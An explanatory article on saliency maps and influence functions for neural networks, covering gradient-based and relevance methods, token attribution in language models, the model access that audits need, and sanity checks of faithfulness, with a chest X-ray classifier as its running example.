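# Saliency maps and influence functions for deep networks: how they work and what access they need

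## What are saliency maps and influence functions?

Saliency maps and influence functions are two methods for explaining the output of a neural network. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a sentence, by how much it matters to one output. An influence function scores each training example by estimating how an output would change if that example had slightly more or less weight in training. Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s, while saliency maps for deep networks grew out of work on image classifiers in the early 2010s.

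Saliency maps are a type of "feature attribution", which scores parts of the input, and influence functions are a type of "data attribution", which scores training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses both terms and adds "component attribution" for methods that score neurons or layers inside the network. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several other families of data attribution methods, including some that track a network through copies saved during training and some that fit a simpler model to predict the result of retraining. Most data attribution work scores single training examples, though some scores individual words, groups of examples or whole datasets.

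### Networks, loss and two gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from an input x and a long list of numbers θ, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the form of the function, and training then sets the parameters.

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a chest X-ray classifier that serves as an example here. The classifier takes a frontal X-ray, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and passes it through 121 layers to output the probability that the image shows pneumonia. The team trained it on 98,637 X-rays, each labelled 1 (pneumonia) or 0 (none). The dataset's creators had extracted these labels automatically from radiology reports, so some may well be wrong.

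Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For CheXNet, the loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Rajpurkar and colleagues also multiplied each loss by a weight so that the rarer pneumonia cases counted for more than the healthy ones.

A gradient is a list of rates of change. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters has one entry for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises and the others stay put. In gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, the computer moves every parameter a small step against its entry:

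θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to θ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. The CheXNet team trained with a refinement of this rule, using 16 images at a time and an initial step size of 0.001. They started from the parameters of a network already trained to classify everyday photographs.

If training continues until the average loss can fall no further, the average gradient is zero. The gradients of individual examples are generally not zero, but they cancel out. For example, one X-ray may push a parameter up while the others together push it down by the same amount. Without that X-ray, the remaining gradients would no longer cancel, and training would end at slightly different parameter values. An influence function estimates this change in the parameters and its effect on an output.

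The same calculus gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. This gradient has one entry per pixel, or 50,176 for a grey image of CheXNet's size. If the entry for some pixel is 0.02, brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.002. The estimate holds only for small changes, since the network is far from linear. A basic saliency map is a picture of these entries. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that this kind of calculation is close to training, because both use backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers. Training changes the weights while the images stay fixed, but their visualisations leave the trained weights unchanged.

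"Gradient" can mean either list. The gradient with respect to the input describes how the trained network's output responds to changes in a single image. The gradient with respect to the parameters describes how training on an example would change the network, and it can be used to link a new X-ray to the X-rays the network was trained on.

### Two questions about one output

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.95 for a new patient's X-ray. On a test set of 420 images, CheXNet scored higher than the average of four radiologists (0.435 against 0.387 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), but a good average is little help to a doctor who doubts this result. She might want to know which parts of the image mattered, and which training images did. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) explain in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*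 that both can matter because a prediction depends on the input and the parameters, and the parameters derive from the training data.

To answer the question about the image, she would look at a saliency map. High scores over a cloudy patch in the lower lung would fit a medical reason for the output, while high scores over a lettered marker at the edge of the film would be suspicious. Rajpurkar and colleagues published similar heatmaps alongside their classifier, but made them with class activation mapping instead of gradients. This method multiplies each feature map from the network's last convolutional layer by the weight that connects it to the diagnosis, adds up the results, and scales the sum to the size of the image. It also requires access to the network's internals.

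To answer the question about training, she would rank the 98,637 training images by influence. The top-ranked images might show similar patches in other patients' lungs. They might instead share the marker, which would suggest where the network learned to rely on it, or a few might be mislabeled. Han and colleagues argue that saliency maps alone are of limited use for debugging, because they can show which inputs were important to a model without showing why.

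Both kinds of score can be positive or negative. In Han and colleagues' version, a word with a positive saliency score supports the prediction and a word with a negative score counts against it. Removing a training example with a positive influence score should lower the model's confidence in the prediction.

Han and colleagues tested whether saliency and influence scores agree about a given output, using BERT, a language model that they had trained further for two tasks. They deleted one word from a test input, recomputed the influence scores, and counted how many of the most influential training examples (the top 0.1%) stayed on the list. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, deleting the word with the highest saliency left 65% of the list in place, against 84% for a word of middling saliency. So the words that mattered most to the output also mattered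 to the choice of training examples. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the strongest supporting word left 46% of the list, while deleting the word that counted most *against* the prediction left only 33%, the reverse of what the team expected. The samples were small, 50 reviews and 30 sentence pairs, but they are enough to show that the scores can disagree, as they did on the task where the answer depends on how words combine.

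Few researchers have tried to combine the two. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* for models that take both images and text, on tasks that included reading chest X-rays. Their method divides a training example's influence among its image regions and phrases, so a user can see which part of a training X-ray influenced the output. They also removed the image from the model's input and ranked the training examples by influence again. In the most extreme case, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.797, where −1 would be a complete reversal. The most influential examples can therefore depend heavily on the input, so a list of them applies to one output rather than to the model as a whole.

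### Where the two tools came from

Simonyan and colleagues worked with a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They identified which pixels of a photograph counted towards a class, such as "dog", using only one backward pass through the network per image. They credited a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for another kind of classifier, but later work on deep networks followed the approach in Simonyan's paper.

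The influence function comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. A single extreme value can move an average by any amount, but it barely moves a median. Frank Hampel, who finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1968, turned this sort of observation into a general tool. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018) credits him with introducing the influence function and describes it as the approximate effect on an estimate of inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation. Hampel (1974), the paper later authors usually cite, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, the rate at which the estimate responds to a small change in the data.

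Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured a data point's influence more directly, by deleting it, fitting the regression again and seeing how much the result changed. In one example, he used American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted the regression line worst was 1956, but deleting it made little difference. The most influential year was 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean War, and neither of the usual warning signs would have singled it out. How odd a data point looks is therefore not a reliable guide to its influence. Cook also showed that, for a linear model, one can calculate the exact effect of every deletion from a single fit, without running the extra regressions.

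No such exact shortcut exists for a deep network. Measuring the effect of each training image on CheXNet directly would require training it 98,637 more times. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought the statisticians' approximation to deep learning, with methods that made it practical to compute. They cite a classic 1980 study with 24 data points and 10 parameters. In *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the AI company Anthropic reported influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

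In the older theory, which assumes many data points and few parameters, the effect of deleting a point approaches a value that depends only on that point. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studies a case closer to modern practice, where the number of data points is comparable to the number of dimensions in each. There, the effect of deleting one example depends on all the others. Cui's analysis, which covers linear models, suggests that influential examples tend to be borderline cases, which the model could most easily have classified the other way. Cui also found qualitative support for this in real data, including a set of pneumonia X-rays.

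### Levels of access

All of these calculations require access to the network, and often to its training data too. Developers of commercial AI systems frequently allow neither. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the kinds of access an outside auditor might have into named levels.

| Level of access | What the outsider can do or see | In the X-ray case |
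|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit an X-ray and read the probability |
| Grey-box | See some internal information as well, such as the activity of certain neurons | Read the values in one layer |
| White-box | Read and run everything inside the model (weights, activations, gradients) and train it further | Hold the file of parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Examine how developers built and deployed the system: training data, source code, documentation, training settings, internal test results | Hold the training images, their labels and the training code |

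Casper and colleagues describe a special case of grey-box access, which they call "de facto white-box" access. An outsider with this access can run any computation on the model, including those that produce gradients, but cannot copy its parameters, for instance because the model stays on the developer's servers.

Outside-the-box access and white-box access cover different things, and a person can have either one without the other. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has white-box access to it but usually no training data. A hospital that supplied X-rays to a developer might have part of the training data but see only the finished network's outputs.

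Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead, and that explanations built from inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit and consider access to the entire training pipeline often unnecessary. They note that query results can clearly be attributed to the system under test, and that the same audit still works after the developer changes how the model is trained. They also acknowledge that black-box audits have blind spots and often need to be supplemented with other information. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement comes from different goals for an audit. A regulator who wants to know whether a classifier misses more pneumonia in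 women than in men can learn a good deal from queries alone, but the doctor with the 0.95 wants a reason for a single output.

A standard saliency map requires the network's gradients with respect to the input, so it needs white-box access or its de facto equivalent, but no training data. An influence function requires gradients with respect to the parameters, which need white-box access, and also the training examples, which are part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

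## How is a saliency map computed?

A saliency map explains one number, so the first step is to choose that number. For CheXNet it could be the probability of pneumonia, or the raw score that the last layer converts into that probability. The choice matters more in a network with many classes, where the probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "cat" has fallen. A map of that probability would mix evidence for dogs with evidence against cats, so many methods use the raw score.

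Some of the main methods use only the gradient with respect to the input. Others use activations (the values the inner layers compute for a given input) or change the rules by which backpropagation carries the score back to the pixels.

| Method | Signal it reads | Backward passes per map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input gradient | 1 |
| Gradient × input | Input gradient, and the input itself | 1 |
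| Integrated Gradients | Input gradients along a path | Usually 20 to 300 |
| SmoothGrad | Input gradients at noisy copies of the input | About 50 |
| Guided backpropagation | Altered backward pass | 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Activations and weights, through its own backward rule | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of one layer, and the gradient with respect to them | 1, stopping at that layer |

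### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score is S(x) = w·x + b. The size of each weight shows how strongly the matching pixel affects the score. Near a particular image x₀, a linear function also approximates the score of a deep network:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The gradient with respect to the input therefore takes the place of the weights. The map shows the absolute value of each entry in the gradient. A colour image has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute values.

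How the gradients are displayed also affects the map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps for everyday photographs. The gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so its sign reveals little about whether the ball mattered. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset. The team also capped the most extreme values, because a few very bright pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black.

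### Saturation

A function with two inputs shows the main weakness of the plain gradient:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁) + 0.1·x₂

The output rises with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1 and is flat after that. It rises slowly with x₂ throughout. At the input (2, 3) the output is 1.3. Setting x₁ to 0 would lower the output by 1, while setting x₂ to 0 would lower it by only 0.3. But the gradient at (2, 3) is (0, 0.1), so a plain gradient map ranks x₂ first and assigns x₁ a score of zero.

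This problem is called saturation. The feature x₁ has already raised the output as far as it can, so a small change in x₁ no longer has any effect. Sankaran (2026) points out in the teaching notes *Saliency Maps* that the function that turns scores into probabilities also flattens when a network is confident. For CheXNet, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95. It shrinks every pixel's entry in the map equally, so their ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it can remove some pixels' entries and not others, as it removed the entry for x₁.

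The gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, since a small change to x₁ at (2, 3) doesn't change the output. But a doctor who asks why the output is 0.95 probably wants to know how much each part of the image contributed to it. Several later methods try to measure this contribution.

### Gradient times input

In a linear model, the product of a weight and its feature is exactly what that feature adds to the score. The same product for a deep network is

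Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the input, and that the gradient alone captures only the classifier's reaction.

In the example, the scores become (0, 0.3). The score for x₂ now matches its contribution, but the score for x₁ is still 0. Multiplying by the input also creates a problem, which Smilkov and colleagues illustrate with a black ball on a white background. If black pixels have the value 0, every pixel of the ball scores 0, so the map can never highlight the ball, even when the network recognises it correctly. The maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the original image.

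### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed saturation by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal. For images they used a black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

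IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path, and the formula multiplies it by the total change in that feature.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the path in the example runs through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 on the first half of the path, where x₁ is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Its average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 in x₁ gives a score of 1. The gradient for x₂ is 0.1 along the whole path, so x₂ scores 0.3. Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ first, and the two scores add up to f(2, 3) − f(0, 0) = 1.3.

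In practice, the computer averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. With five points in the example, x₁ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only two of these lie before the flat region, so x₁ scores 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 points it scores 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the change in output, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the two match and using more steps if they do not.

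#### The axioms

The team could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. They argued instead from axioms, properties that they thought any such method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.
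- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom. The points (2, 3) and (0, 3) differ only in x₁, and their outputs are 1.3 and 0.3, but the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero at (2, 3). Any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity, because the one feature that differs must account for the whole change in output.

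Other methods also satisfy these axioms, including integration along a curved path. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal credit when they have equal input values and equal baseline values. Averaging over several paths can also do this, with different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the features could switch from baseline to input, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that later proofs also single out Integrated Gradients, but that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

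#### The baseline

None of the axioms determines the baseline, and changing it can reverse the ranking. The table shows three baselines for the example.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 3) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From (1, 0), the whole path lies in the flat region, so x₁ again scores zero and x₂ ranks first. All three rows are correct, but each explains the difference from its own starting point.

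Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A black image often meets both conditions, and an image of random noise can too. A black baseline still has the drawback that black pixels in the input always score zero, because they do not differ from it.

The team used the method to illustrate predictions and to find faults in networks. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the word "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the team to a flaw in the network's design.

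### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image for no obvious reason. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates over tiny distances. They moved from one photograph to another that a person could not tell apart from it, and the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps M:

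SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Judged by eye, the maps generally looked best when σ was 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

The same averaging can detect a feature's effect outside a flat region if σ is large enough. In the two-input example with σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies have x₁ below 1, so the averaged gradient is about (0.16, 0.1) and x₁ ranks first. With σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the copies have x₁ below 1, and x₂ ranks first again. The noise level therefore affects which features the map highlights, as well as how smooth it looks.

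Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, traced the instability to the network's curvature. For a one-layer network f(x) = H(w·x), they showed that the plain gradient map changes by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

when the input moves from x to x′. Maps can therefore change abruptly where the function bends sharply. They trained networks on deliberately perturbed images, which made the maps sparser and steadier under input noise. On ImageNette, a small set of photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. Retraining also produces a different network, so it cannot clean up an explanation of a model already in use.

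### Changing the backward pass

Many image networks use ReLUs, units that output their input z when it is positive and zero otherwise. In ordinary backpropagation, a signal g returning from the layers above passes through a ReLU only if z was positive. The deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, instead passes the signal only if g itself is positive. It relies on max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small area, to record where those values were.

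In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling layers. DeconvNet did not produce sharp, recognisable images from the network's higher layers, so they combined DeconvNet's rule for ReLUs with that of ordinary backpropagation. In the resulting method, guided backpropagation, a signal passes back through a ReLU only if both the ReLU's forward input z and the incoming backward signal g are positive.

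| z | g | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The images were much cleaner, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient. Guided backpropagation also discards evidence that works by suppressing another unit. For example, a network can compute min(1, x₁) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁). The signal returning to this ReLU is always −1, and guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, so x₁ scores zero everywhere, even at x₁ = 0.5, where the output rises one for one with it. Later tests also cast doubt on whether the crisp images depend on what a network has learned.

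#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, did without derivatives altogether. Their method, known as LRP, treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same from layer to layer. In the basic rule, neuron j passes relevance back to neuron i in proportion to what i contributed to it:

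Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of i times the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the sum of zᵢⱼ over all i, plus a constant bias term. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the layer above.

Suppose that j has a relevance of 2, no bias, and two inputs contributing 3 and 1. They receive 1.5 and 0.5. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they nearly cancel, and the inputs receive 60 and −58. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies for such extreme values. One adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. The other divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

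Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Because LRP follows a network's internal steps, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a fundamental weakness. The example shows how much it can matter when α = 1 and β = 0:

- If the network computes min(1, x₁) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), the ReLU outputs 0 at x₁ = 2. The positive contributions to the output are 0.3 from x₂ and 1 from the bias. The scores are (0, 0.3), and the bias absorbs the rest.
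- If it computes the same quantity as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 1), the positive contributions are 2 from x₁ and 0.3 from x₂. They divide the output of 1.3 in proportion, which gives about (1.13, 0.17).

The ranking reverses even though the outputs are always the same. A user who wants to know how one particular network reached its answer might accept this, but one who wants to know how the output depends on the input has more reason to object.

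### Grad-CAM

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that separates the classes. It uses the output of the last convolutional layer, which consists of many feature maps. Each feature map Aᵏ is a coarse grid showing where in the image the network detected some fairly abstract pattern, such as part of an object.

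The method first measures how much each feature map matters to the class score y, by averaging a gradient over the Z cells of the grid:

aₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

This gradient is taken with respect to the inner activations, not the input or the parameters. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero, so that only support for the class remains:

Map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

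Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224-pixel image. A map this coarse can locate a cat but cannot show that its stripes mattered. To add detail, the team also multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map. This combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, relies on the same altered backward pass as guided backpropagation.

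Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, which CheXNet used for its heatmaps and which works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer. On those networks, the two methods give the same map, except for its scale and Grad-CAM's removal of negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM maps to draw boxes around objects. When the network had five guesses at the class, these boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for boxes based on plain gradients in the same network. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM finds objects, though a network may also rely on the background.

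### Saliency maps for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A token can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, but the numbers in its embedding can, so saliency methods use the gradient with respect to the embedding. This gradient has one entry for each number in the list, so a further step has to reduce it to a single score per token.

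One option is the length of the gradient. Another is gradient times input, summed over the whole embedding:

scoreₜ = eₜ · ∂S/∂eₜ

where eₜ is the embedding of token t and S is the number to explain. If an embedding is (1, −2) and its gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, while the length of the gradient is about 0.32. The first figure estimates how much S would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and the second shows how strongly S responds to a change in any direction. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their saliency scores, uses the first kind, with S as the log-probability of a possible answer.

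Integrated Gradients works on embeddings too, usually from a baseline of all zeros, which is not the embedding of any real token. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit. *GrAInS* (2025) used plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to find influential tokens in language models and in models that also take images, and found Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the three.

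#### One map per generated token

A classifier gives one output, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token has its own map, so a 200-token answer has 200 maps. Each map covers the prompt and the tokens generated so far, because the model uses both to generate the next one.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". A map for "noir" over all the preceding tokens concentrates on "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next word. If the calculation holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the map concentrates on "black". A user can also explain the whole answer by taking S as the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. All of these maps are legitimate, but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from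 needs a map of the prompt.

Nguyen measured the difference with Integrated Gradients on a small open model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. Another 10% went to the system prompt, the general instructions before the question. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the marker that opens the text. When the scores were restricted to the prompt, only a little over half of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same. The exact shares would presumably differ for longer prompts and answers.

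The map also depends on which number it explains. Nguyen compared maps for a token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of that probability. The rank correlations between the maps ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers separate gradient methods for the score of one token, the model's whole set of predictions and its confidence.

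Completeness can fail in some language models. Nguyen tested a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can switch suddenly along the path from the baseline, and the gradient does not capture the jump. The typical gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so users of such a model cannot rely on more steps to close it. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the gap to 17% at 200 steps. The scores were still useful for ranking, and beat random orderings for 91% of tokens in a deletion test.

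Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that methods based on a linear approximation miss much of how these models generate text. They add second derivatives, which capture the output's curvature, and measure the information lost when tokens are masked. Second derivatives alone would not solve the saturation problem, because they are also zero at (2, 3) in the two-input example.

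#### Attention weights

People sometimes read a language model's attention weights as a saliency map. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer updates the information at one position by mixing in information from other positions. An attention weight is the share that one position takes from another. The weights are easy to extract and add up to 1, so they look like importance scores.

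However, an attention weight belongs to one component, or "head", of one layer, and it does not show how the information affects the output. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their information at full strength would raise the next word's score by 0.1 and 5 respectively. Their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight matters more. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related point about older translation networks, where words could also affect the output by routes that bypassed attention.

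*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often agree poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the value of attention as an explanation depends on how one defines explanation and tests for it.

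Attention weights can still be one ingredient of a saliency map. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, combine them with the information they carry, in models that answer questions about images. The contribution of token p to the score of the next word is

cₚ = Σ α × WₒWᵥhₚ × E

with the sum running over all layers and heads. Here α is the attention weight, hₚ is the model's internal representation of token p, the matrices Wₒ and Wᵥ determine what the head passes on, and E converts the result into a score for the word. Arranging the positive contributions of the image tokens in a grid gives a map. It reads only activations and weights, and needs no backward pass.

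Gong and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to run throughout training, where they rewarded a model for using the relevant part of an image. They accept that it may be less faithful than slower methods, since it counts only direct contributions, not those that pass through other tokens. In a test on image captions, it did better than attention weights alone. Removing its top-ranked 5% of pixels lowered the log-likelihood of the original caption to 71 on a scale from 0 (blank image) to 100 (full image), compared with 84 for attention weights. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the team multiplies the attention weights between the image and the reasoning by those between the reasoning and the answer. The resulting map covers only the visual information that reached the answer through the written reasoning.

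## Does a saliency map show what the network relied on?

A saliency map is faithful if the parts of the input it scores highly are the parts the network used. A person looking at the map can only judge whether the highlighted parts make sense, and networks often use parts that don't. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing, for example, the input or the network's parameters and checking whether the map and the output respond as they should.

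### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

Saliency maps have been most clearly successful at exposing shortcuts, features that predict the label in a dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers that both recognised horses very accurately. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image statistically. Heatmaps made with LRP highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner of the image for the other classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source, and the tags had gone unnoticed in the dataset of 9,963 images.

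The team then edited some photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence of what the classifier relied on than the heatmap, which suggested where to look.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut, treating blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of non-square ones, and in aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, but found it with a program that sorts heatmaps into clusters. The clusters revealed that the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes. Changing the style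 of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained parameters with random values, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until every layer was random, and compared the resulting maps with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained values in the others. If a method describes what the network learned, its map should change greatly when the learned parameters are replaced.

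The label test involves training a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels. This network can only guess on new images, because its training labels had nothing to do with the pictures. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot show how images relate to labels.

| Method | After randomising the parameters | After shuffling the labels |
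|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the object keeps a positive score |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed the parameter test. Maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector often picks out the object in a photograph, so a viewer could easily mistake its output for an explanation.

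Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this resemblance to the structure of image networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map whatever the weights are. Methods that multiply by the input have a further problem, because the outline of a bird in a gradient × input map may come from the photograph. When the team multiplied the same photograph by two different sets of random numbers, the results still looked alike.

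The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began when signs were kept, but stayed high when only absolute values were compared. A user who displays only absolute values could miss the difference between a trained network and a largely random one.

#### Do the tests themselves mislead?

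In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of task had distorted the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A map for a random network may highlight it too, because nothing else is there. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly.

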